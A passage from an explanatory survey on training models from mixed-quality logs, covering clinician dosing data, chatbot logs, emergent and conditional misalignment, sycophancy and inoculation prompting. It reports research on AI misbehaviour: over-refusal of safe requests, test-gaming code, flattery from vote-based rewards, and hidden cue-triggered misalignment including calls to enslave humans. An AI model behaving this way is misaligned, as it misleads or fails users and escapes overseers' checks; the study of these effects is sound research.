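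Another approach is to infer the limits themselves. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning assumes that operators pursue a known reward while respecting unwritten limits, and looks for limits that explain why they passed up actions with high rewards. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) brings this idea to medical records. In a common formulation, an operator chooses action $a$ with probability

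$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{r(s,a)}\,\mathbb{1}[a \text{ is allowed}]}{\sum_{a'} e^{r(s,a')}\,\mathbb{1}[a' \text{ is allowed}]},$$

where $r$ is the reward and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for allowed actions and 0 for forbidden ones.

Suppose clinicians who considered only reward would choose a low dose 20% of the time, a medium dose 30% and a high dose 50%. The log contains 100 decisions, none of them a high dose. If high doses are forbidden, the expected shares of low and medium doses rise to 40% and 60%, which doubles the probability of every recorded decision. The method therefore infers that clinicians treat high doses as off limits.

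In a mixed log, a single high dose among the 100 decisions rules out a strict limit, whether it came from a reckless clinician or from a careful one with an unusually sick patient. A softer limit that tolerates a few exceptions would still fit the log, but someone has to decide how many to allow.

The inference also depends on the reward being correct. Clinicians may avoid high doses in mild cases because such doses are unnecessary rather than dangerous. If the reward doesn't reflect this, the method will wrongly classify these unnecessary doses as forbidden.

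### Telling clinicians apart

In an experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians working without advice chose, as a group, an average of 7.7 different treatments for the same written case, out of 14 to 16 available. They all had the same information about the patient, so differences in severity can't explain the spread.

The experiment can't show which physicians are habitually bold because, although the researchers knew who made each decision, each participant handled only one case without advice. A physician who chose a high dose might do so every time, or might have read that one case differently. Estimating a personal style requires many decisions by the same person, as it did for the chess players and robot operators.

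Hospital records contain many decisions, but they reintroduce confounding. Suppose two doctors follow the same rule, giving high doses to 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. Death rates are the same as in the earlier example. In Doctor A's unit, 80% of patients are severe cases, and in Doctor B's, 20% are.

| | High doses | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 74% | 29.4% |
| Doctor B | 26% | 11.0% |

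Doctor A looks bolder and more dangerous, although both doctors would treat any given patient identically. A method such as ILEED, which estimates skill from how well an operator's actions fit a shared policy, would rate them alike if the record measured severity properly. Otherwise, the doctors would seem to act differently in the same state, and the method could rate one of them as less skilled.

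Doctors can be compared fairly only if their patients are similar. This is roughly true when a rota assigns each new patient to whoever is on duty, because the assignment is then mostly random. But several clinicians may adjust the doses during a single stay, so the log would need to record who made each decision, not just which doctor was responsible for the patient.

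## Chat logs: how a share of harmful replies changes a language model

The share of harmful replies in a chatbot's log depends on its users as well as on the chatbot. The same chatbot gives more violent replies to people who ask for violent stories.

### How a conversation becomes a training example

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To train it on a recorded conversation, developers treat all the text so far as the state $s_t$ and the next token of the assistant's reply as the action $a_t$. They then minimise

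$$-\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{reply}} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

which is behavioural cloning with cross-entropy. The sum usually leaves out the user's words, as it does in the experiments of Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. The model therefore learns to answer a rude message, not to write one. The operator is whoever wrote the reply, either a person or another chatbot.

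Users still affect what the model learns. Their requests determine which situations appear in the log, and their votes can determine which replies developers keep or reward.

Longer replies also supply more training tokens. Replies in WildChat, a large public log, average about 441 tokens. If a refusal takes 40 tokens, refusals supply only 8% of the training tokens in a log with equal numbers of refusals and average-length replies. This affects whether the model refuses less than the 8% figure suggests, because the first few words of a reply usually determine whether it is a refusal.

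### What two public logs contain

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat* by offering the public free use of ChatGPT in exchange for consent to publish the conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, they collected just over a million conversations in 68 languages from about 205,000 IP addresses. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the replies in 76% of the conversations, and versions of GPT-4 in the rest.

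The team ran two automatic classifiers over the log to find toxic messages. At least one classifier flagged 10.46% of user messages and 6.58% of replies, but both flagged only 3.73% and 2.50%. The team read messages that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic, so the higher figures are probably closer to the truth. Of the user messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged, 88.51% were sexual.

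A few users supplied much of this material. One prompt designed to make ChatGPT write explicit text appears 3,903 times but came from 211 users, and it got a flagged reply 62% of the time. The operator, ChatGPT, also changed during the period the logs cover. In April and May 2023, its replies were toxic more often than user messages were. The share of toxic replies then fell sharply, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an OpenAI update on 27 June.

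The WildChat researchers also trained a small model on the raw log up to 16 July 2023, which mostly covers the more toxic period. The model scored 6.35 out of 10 on a test of answer quality, slightly above two similar open models, but the test did not measure safety. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. It has huge spikes of activity that don't look like conversation, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only the part before September 2024.

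Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a dataset of a million conversations with 25 models from a website where visitors could compare chatbots. OpenAI's classifier flagged 54,427 of them, about 5%, and missed others that the team found by hand. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the dataset's conversations as evaluation sessions in which users probed the models, so people using a chatbot for work may produce fewer conversations like the flagged ones.

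The table shows how often each model's conversations contained a flagged user message or a flagged reply. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the team gave each model the same 50 prompts designed to get harmful replies.

| Model | Conversations | Flagged user message | Flagged reply | Flagged reply, same 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 22.8% | 21.6% | – |
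| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 3.2% | 2.7% | 66% |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 4.9% | 3.4% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 5.0% | 1.5% | 34% |
| Claude-2 | 2,241 | 3.5% | 0.8% | 18% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 2.8% | 0.2% | 16% |

Vicuna-33B looks eight times as harmful as the smaller Vicuna model, but its users also sent flagged messages seven times as often. This is the same confounding that made Doctor A look more dangerous than Doctor B. The 50 shared prompts allow a fairer comparison, and the models still differ a great deal on them.

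### Adding a few hundred refusals

In 2023 many open models trained to follow instructions also followed harmful ones. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, trained a model on 20,000 general instructions, read 50 of its replies to malicious requests, and judged 44 unsafe. They then trained more models with 100 to 2,000 safety examples added. To make the examples, they took questions that people had written to provoke harmful replies, reworded them as instructions, and had GPT-3.5 write safe answers, mostly refusals.

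Replies became less harmful with 100 safety examples, or 0.5% of the data, and much less harmful with 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8%). Scores on general benchmarks did not fall. But with 2,000 safety examples (9.1%), the model responded with needless caution to more than half of 50 safe prompts. Many of these prompts, such as a question about killing weeds, only sounded dangerous.

The mixture formula for cloning helps explain both results. General instructions include few harmful requests, so refusals can supply most of the examples for such requests even when they make up only 0.5% of the log. Similarly, *OnCue*'s demonstrations of safe driving could make up most of the examples for the situations they cover.

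The needless refusals could arise because the network responds in similar ways to requests with similar wording. Suppose the word "kill" appears in 5% of the safety examples and 0.05% of the general instructions. Refusals then make up a third of the examples containing that word if there are 100 safety examples, and 91% if there are 2,000. Bianchi and colleagues similarly suspect that the cause is too few training examples of safe requests that resemble unsafe ones.

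Training the model to refuse questions, such as how to break into a house, protected it less well against similar requests phrased as commands, such as to write a guide to breaking in.

### Narrow bad examples, broad misbehaviour

Bad training examples on one subject can affect a model's replies on very different subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, meaning they trained the finished model further on a smaller dataset. The dataset contained 6,000 requests for help with programming, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning to the user about it.

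The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks, as expected. But it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, whereas the original model gave none. These answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that someone tired of her husband hire a hitman. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

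Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. The researchers therefore think the effect depends on the intention the replies seem to reveal, rather than on the code alone.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause of misalignment inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

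Strengthening this feature also made the original model better at predicting the bad replies in the training data. Fine-tuning could therefore bring out a character the model had learned in its earlier training, one that behaves badly on every subject. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web documents that included stories about villains and domination.

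### How much bad data it takes

Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Models trained on health advice began to misbehave on unrelated questions when 25% of the advice was subtly wrong. For models trained on code, this took 75% insecure code, and even then the effect was mild. In both domains, the toxic persona feature was already more active at 5% bad data, when the models still gave no misaligned answers. Developers could perhaps use such a feature as an early warning, though the team found it by studying models they already knew were misaligned.

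Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran similar tests in four domains, also with 6,000 examples and GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of poor or dangerous answers to 100 questions in the model's own domain when the errors in the training examples were obvious. The last column shows the finance model's rate of harmful answers to questions outside finance.

| Wrong examples | Code | Finance | Health | Law | Finance model, other subjects |
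|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 9% | 8% | 0% |
| 75% | 29% | 57% | 55% | 41% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 49% | 84% | 75% | 90% | 22.5% |

According to the paper's abstract, training data that is 10% to 25% wrong badly damages a model's performance in its domain, but the share of poor or dangerous answers barely rose in these figures. The share of excellent answers did fall sharply. In finance, it fell from 89% for the original model to 16% for the one trained on 90% correct data. However, the researchers did not fine-tune a model on correct answers alone, so the drop could come from the style of the training answers rather than their errors.

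When half the training data was bad, about 10% of the models' answers were bad, compared with the 50% expected if they copied in proportion. Part of the reason is that the team tested at a temperature of zero, which makes a model always take the most probable option. If each answer were a single choice between good and bad, the models would give no bad answers when the bad share was below 50% and only bad answers when it was above. Real answers involve hundreds of choices, and the measured curve lies between that sudden jump and a straight line. The models had also answered well before fine-tuning, and one pass through 6,000 examples may not have erased that habit.

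The mixture formula gives no prediction for unrelated questions, because it divides by how often a situation appears in the log. A question about a husband never appears in a log of programming tasks, so the formula would divide by zero. The model's answer to such a question depends on how the network generalises from its training examples.

A steady internal change could still look like a threshold in the model's answers. Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned answer start at −8 and rise by 2 for each additional 25 percentage points of bad data. The chance of a misaligned answer is then 0.03% with no bad data, 0.25% at a quarter, 1.8% at half, 12% at three quarters and 50% when all the data are bad. A sample of 100 answers would probably contain no misaligned ones at a quarter and about 12 at three quarters. This explanation would fit the early rise in the persona feature, but Wang and colleagues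 did not test it.

The number of bad examples matters as well as their share. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers were misaligned. A random 5% of the same data, or 295 examples, had at least as strong an effect, while 1% had little effect. None of these sets contained good advice, so the bad share was always 100%. A few hundred bad examples may therefore be enough to misalign a model when there are no good ones to counteract them.

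The bad examples also differed in their effect. Paulo and colleagues estimated each one's influence on the model's misaligned answers, much as CUPID does for robot demonstrations. The rate of misaligned answers ranged from about 20% to 60%, depending on which 5% of the examples they chose. Removing the least influential fifth of the bad advice raised the rate from 45% to almost 55%, so deleting bad examples doesn't always help. These estimates worked best for the model that produced them, so no single list of the most harmful examples is likely to suit every model.

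### Misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss

In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and helpful chat replies. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the researchers told it to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code in the data and 25.0% with 90%. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 31.2% and 43.3%. Some misalignment remained even when insecure code made up 5% of the mix.

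The mixture formula may explain why the overall share mattered so little here. If 0.5% of the chat data also involves code, insecure replies make up 98% of the examples involving code when they are 20% of all the data, and 91% when they are 5%. Adding ordinary chat would therefore barely dilute the bad examples in the situations that resemble them. The formula does not explain why a request for Python formatting should bring out malicious opinions.

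The cue can also be a topic. In another test, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip.

Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model for another 35 steps on secure code, with four examples per step. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, and the same amount of good health advice reduced them to 0.5%. Those 140 examples would be only 2.3% of a combined log, so shuffling them in with the 6,000 bad ones would probably have done little. The order of training matters, and a formula based on shares doesn't account for it.

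But some other kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to normal after 180 steps, and the model repaired with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Dubiński and colleagues did much more repair training, using up to 10,000 helpful and harmless replies after the insecure code. Their model passed the ordinary tests but still gave misaligned answers when a prompt contained cues related to code.

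It is also not easy to teach a model the narrow task without the broad misbehaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found none that clearly kept a model better behaved while fitting the narrow data equally well.

These thresholds are not directly comparable with WildChat's 6.58% of toxic replies. Most of the experiments used artificial datasets in which the assistant volunteers bad code or advice to someone who wanted good help, whereas much of the toxic material in WildChat is sexual text that the user requested. Betley and colleagues' comparison with requested insecure code suggests that requested toxic replies should cause less broad misbehaviour. However, Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained on that kind of code data still misbehaved when prompts resembled the training requests.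 Toxicity classifiers would also miss most of the bad advice in these experiments, because harmful advice, such as a recommendation to skip the doctor, can be calm and polite.

### Learning from users' approval

Developers can also use users' votes in the log to choose what a model learns. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned one small model on 39,000 vote-selected conversations with open models, and another on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The first scored 5.86 out of 10 for answer quality and the second 6.03. The second also had more text to learn from, but the result suggests that selecting conversations by vote did not make up for weaker operators.

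Approval can also reward the wrong behaviour. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. The model first imitates ideal replies written by people or other models. It then writes its own replies, and reinforcement learning makes the highly rated ones more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, including measures of whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

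OpenAI believes that the votes and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the votes were probably only part of the cause. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A small change in how rewards are weighted can affect a model more than a change of the same size in a log it copies. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval counts for 30% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, at 0.71 to 0.69. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery whenever it faces this choice. A model that copies its log would flatter only 10 percentage points more often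 if the share of flattery in the log rose from 30% to 40%. These numbers are illustrative because OpenAI's account does not give the real weights.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The trial relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to detecting replies that people liked but that served them badly. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later said it would add one, and would treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a launch even when user trials look good.

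## Language models trained with labels for good and bad text

Developers can train a language model on a log that includes bad text without making it write that way by default. They label each piece of text as good or bad, train the model on all of it with the labels included, and ask for good text when they use the model. Researchers call this conditional training. It resembles setting a cost target in the robot experiments, but with a label instead of a number.

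### A marker before every sentence

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied the idea to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. Each model had only 124 million parameters and was trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The three tasks were avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal details such as phone numbers, and writing Python code that follows the official style guide.

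An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code, and the team put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each one based on its rating. They left 1% of sentences unmarked, which slightly improved the model's general ability. To generate text, they started the model off with the "good" marker.

The team compared conditional training with filtering, which discarded documents with poor average scores and repeated the rest until the model had trained on the same number of tokens. On the first task, the average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with conditional training. Filtering also did well and gave the best score for code style. But on personal details and code, it reduced general ability more than any other method, measured by how far the model's predictions were from those of a much larger model. On a test of whether code works, with 100 attempts per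 problem, filtering matched ordinary training but conditional training did worse.

The same scorers labelled the training text and graded the results, so toxic text that the classifier missed would have counted as clean in both training and evaluation. When another language model searched for prompts that provoked bad text over ten rounds, scores kept getting worse for every training method, although conditional training still scored up to ten times better than ordinary training on the first two tasks.

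Adding markers earlier in training improved the final score on personal details, where lower is better. The score was 0.0013 with markers throughout training, 0.0018 with markers in only the second half, and 0.0023 with markers in only about the last tenth. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) also found a benefit from introducing safety data at the start or a fifth of the way through.

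### What wrong labels let through

Suppose 20% of the text is bad and the labels are right 90% of the time for both kinds. Of every 100 sentences, 72 are good and labelled good, while 2 are bad and labelled good. So 2 in 74, or 2.7%, of the text labelled good is still bad. In general, if a share $b$ of the text is bad and the labels have accuracy $a$, the bad fraction of the text labelled good is

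$$\frac{b(1-a)}{b(1-a)+(1-b)a}.$$

A model that reproduces this fraction independently in each sentence has a 24% chance of writing at least one bad sentence in ten.

The labels divide the odds of bad text by the same factor in every situation (nine, if they are 90% accurate), so more bad text remains in situations where it was more common to begin with.

| Bad text in this situation | Left under the "good" label, 90% accuracy | Left under the "good" label, 99% accuracy |
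|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 90% | 50% | 8.3% |

If nine in ten replies to an insult are abusive, half of the replies labelled good are abusive. This is the same problem as in the near-collision example, with abusive writers in place of reckless drivers.

If a filter used the same classifier, 2.7% of the text it kept would also be bad. But it would discard 26 of every 100 sentences in the example, 8 of them good. Labelling keeps all of them in training, so developers can set a stricter cut-off without discarding good text. If a stricter classifier catches 99% of bad text but wrongly rejects 30% of good text, only 0.4% of what it labels good is bad. A filter using it would discard that 30% of good text. Korbak and colleagues set a very strict cut-off for toxicity, at about 0.0006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

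Real labelling errors are also not random. A classifier may catch every insult but miss a fifth of the bad advice. If the two kinds are equally common, it catches 90% of bad text, but everything it misses is bad advice. The language model then learns to associate such advice with the "good" label.

### Labelling chat logs by their source

Sometimes developers know who wrote a reply but not how good it is. *OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. GPT-4 wrote the replies in roughly 6,000 of them, and the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the rest. The team put the source's name in front of each speaker's turn, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on all the conversations, and always used the GPT-4 label when generating replies afterwards. Here the log recorded the source of each reply, whereas the driving policies with style codes had to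 infer a style from behaviour.

They also gave GPT-3.5 conversations a tenth of the weight of GPT-4 conversations. If all conversations are equally long, this raises the GPT-4 conversations' share of the total weight from 9% to about 48%.

The team derived the weights from a reward $r_c$ for each source $c$. The ideal policy for a request $x$ and reply $y$ is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_c(y \mid x, c)\, e^{r_c/\beta},$$

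where $\pi_c$ is the behaviour of that source in the log and $\beta$ sets the strength of the reward. Every reply from one source has the same reward, so the exponential cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. With unlimited data and a large enough network, the weights would therefore change nothing once the labels were in place. In practice they influence which source a limited network fits best.

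The results fit this. The table shows how often the model's replies beat those of older OpenAI models, averaged over three tests with an AI judge.

| Training data and method | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 conversations only | 42.8% |
| All conversations, no labels or weights | 52.7% |
| All conversations, weights only | 60.5% |
| GPT-4 conversations only | 64.5% |
| All conversations, labels only | 74.0% |
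| All conversations, labels and weights | 77.3% |

Keeping the weaker operator's replies (those from GPT-3.5) with a label worked better than deleting them, and deleting them worked better than mixing them in unlabelled. Using the GPT-3.5 label at test time reduced performance substantially, so the model had learned to treat the two sources differently.

These tests measured helpfulness, not safety. Labelling text by source also works badly when an operator is usually good but has one dangerous habit, because the model learns the habit along with the good behaviour. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that judging quality by source alone may be too simple.

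### Toxic text that made toxicity easier to suppress

Even unlabelled bad text can be useful if developers correct the model later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two training runs at each step.

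More 4chan text generally made the untreated models more toxic. Of the several ways the team tried to suppress this, the most effective was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a toxic direction while it generates text. For steering, they chose the 30 attention heads (small components of the network) whose activity best separated toxic from harmless text.

With steering, toxicity fell as the toxic share of the pretraining data rose to 10%. Above 10%, toxicity went up again but stayed below the level of the model trained on clean text. The table compares clean pretraining with the 10% mix. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

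| Later treatment | ToxiGen: clean, 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts: clean, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4, 49.5 | 31.2, 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1, 29.1 | 31.0, 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on good replies | 39.3, 37.6 | 28.0, 25.8 |
| Training on preferred replies | 38.9, 27.5 | 29.7, 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3, 16.3 | 24.8, 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8, 2.6 | 13.3, 7.1 |

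Strong steering damaged the 10% model's ability to predict ordinary text more than the clean model's, so it is fairer to compare the 10% model under weak steering with the clean model under medium steering. In that comparison, the 10% model predicted text better and was much less toxic on ToxiGen (16.3 against 28.3), with almost no difference on RealToxicityPrompts (20.1 against 20.4).

Li and colleagues explain the benefit by how a network stores concepts. It represents many of them as directions in its internal activity, and with more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other:

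$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. If toxicity overlaps with medical vocabulary by 0.8, moving one unit away from toxicity also moves the model 0.8 units along the medical direction. In a toy network with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a rare concept became less entangled as its share of the data grew. In the real models, a simple classifier could detect toxicity slightly more accurately from the activity of the average head after training with 25% 4chan text, and more heads were especially good at it. Steering could then act on toxicity with fewer side effects.

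The best share of bad text depends on the treatment. Training on preferred replies worked about equally well at 10% and 15%, and the team says developers should find their own figure by experiment. An attack that searches for harmful prompts succeeded 38.5% of the time against the strongly steered 10% model and 46% of the time against the steered clean model. That difference could be due to chance, since the test used 200 prompts.

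### When removing text works better

Other studies favour filtering, at least for some harms. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data, and the resulting models lacked the dangerous knowledge and resisted attempts to restore it. It contrasts this result with findings on toxicity, where models pretrained on filtered text and then trained for safety were sometimes easier to attack than those pretrained on unfiltered text. One explanation is that a model must be able to recognise an insult to avoid writing one, but can refuse to help make a pathogen without knowing how to make it.

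*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studied the effect of training on text about AI. Filtering out this text made models less likely to choose misaligned actions. Adding documents about misaligned AI, at about 1% of the training tokens, raised the misalignment rate from 45% to 51% on one set of questions. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment far more than filtering did.

This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, whose models also got worse with bad text before any treatment, so much of the apparent disagreement is about later training. The kind of harm matters too, since the model sometimes needs to lose a fact and sometimes a habit. Training scale could also matter, because *Alignment Pretraining* used 500 billion tokens of ordinary text and Li and colleagues used about 20 billion. But no experiment here varied scale while keeping the harm and the later training fixed.

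Who controls the finished model matters as well. If a company publishes the weights of the 10% model, anyone can switch off the steering and get a model more toxic than one trained on clean text. With the clean-text model, they would have to add the missing knowledge, which is harder.

Developers can also combine the approaches. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and personal details out of pretraining text, then training a separate version of the model for safety and merging what it learned into the final model. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) scatters a warning tag through unsafe passages. During generation, the program avoids continuations that seem likely to lead to the tag, so the model needs no "good" label. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) argues that simple filtering can leave a model unable to handle unsafe input, and points to encouraging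 results from rewriting text and adding special tokens.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting uses an ordinary instruction as the label. Developers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples that show it, then leave the request out when they use the model. Two teams developed the idea at the same time and gave their papers the same main title.

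In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered general questions in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the team added "You always speak in Spanish" to only the Spanish half of the training data, the model reliably answered in French. The instruction worked like a label on one operator's half of a mixed log, and the model took its default behaviour from the other half.

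They also added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to examples of insecure code. This nearly eliminated emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour to unrelated subjects, but the model still wrote insecure code without the instruction.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad reply less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. With the usual cross-entropy objective, the push to raise a token's score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it. If an instruction raises $p$ from 0.05 to 0.9, the push drops from 0.95 to 0.1. The instruction's meaning matters, because a similar-looking prompt that did not mention the flaws in the code gave no protection.

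Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested four other settings in *Inoculation Prompting*. In one, every training example was a program written to pass the one test shown and fail on other inputs. Models trained with prompts requesting this cheating wrote correct programs more often than models trained without the request, and they beat the original model with two of the four prompts. In another setting, models were trained on 24,000 toxic but persuasive Reddit replies. Four of the five training prompts reduced harassment more than ordinary training followed by a safety instruction at test time, and the replies became slightly more persuasive.

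In four of the five cases, prompts that produced more of the bad behaviour before training usually protected better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth case fits Tan and colleagues' explanation less well, because the prompts worked even though none of them made the original coding model cheat. The prompts may therefore also act as plain labels that training ties to the bad behaviour.

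Small changes in wording can alter the effect. In a test of flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Early results also suggested that protection weakens with longer training. Two of the six models became more willing to misbehave when asked to, which is a problem if users write their own prompts.

### When the label comes back, or something like it

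If training ties a behaviour to an instruction, restoring the instruction should bring the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on this data without an added instruction gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual format as those 90 examples. The researchers then trained new models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these models almost never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but did so nearly 100% of the time with it.

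Some other prompts had a similar effect, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied widely between training runs. With a different inoculation prompt, the trained behaviour appeared only when the test prompt was very similar to the inoculation prompt. In models inoculated on insecure code, harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" also led to misaligned answers.

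*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. A prompt revived the behaviour more strongly when the internal state it produced in the network was closer to the one produced by the inoculation prompt. Similarity between these states predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity between the texts. An instruction and its opposite share most of their words and their subject, so they may produce similar states.

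Leakage was smaller when the training replies came from the model itself. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on trivia questions with an instruction to answer falsely, paired with false answers. When they included the same instruction with unrelated questions, 21.6% of answers were misaligned if another model had written the training replies, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had. For a different model, including written reasoning in the training examples cut the rate to 3.1%, from 18.4% in an earlier version without it. The reasoning may help by giving a harmless explanation for each false answer.

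Conditional training has the same weakness. Someone who can insert the "bad" marker can request bad text, and a model that almost always saw a marker in training may behave unpredictably without one. Korbak and colleagues left 1% of sentences unmarked, which gave their model some practice without markers, but those sentences could be good or bad, so the model didn't learn a safe default from them.

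*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the trigger. It keeps the inoculation prompt for examples that contain the unwanted behaviour and pairs clean examples with neutral prompts, unrelated statements and instructions that mean the opposite, so the training data shows good behaviour after many of the prompts that might otherwise trigger bad behaviour. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) instead adds a later stage that restores the inoculation prompt and trains the model to reply as it would have without the prompt. Both methods require developers to know which part of the log is bad, or at least which prompt they used to mark it.
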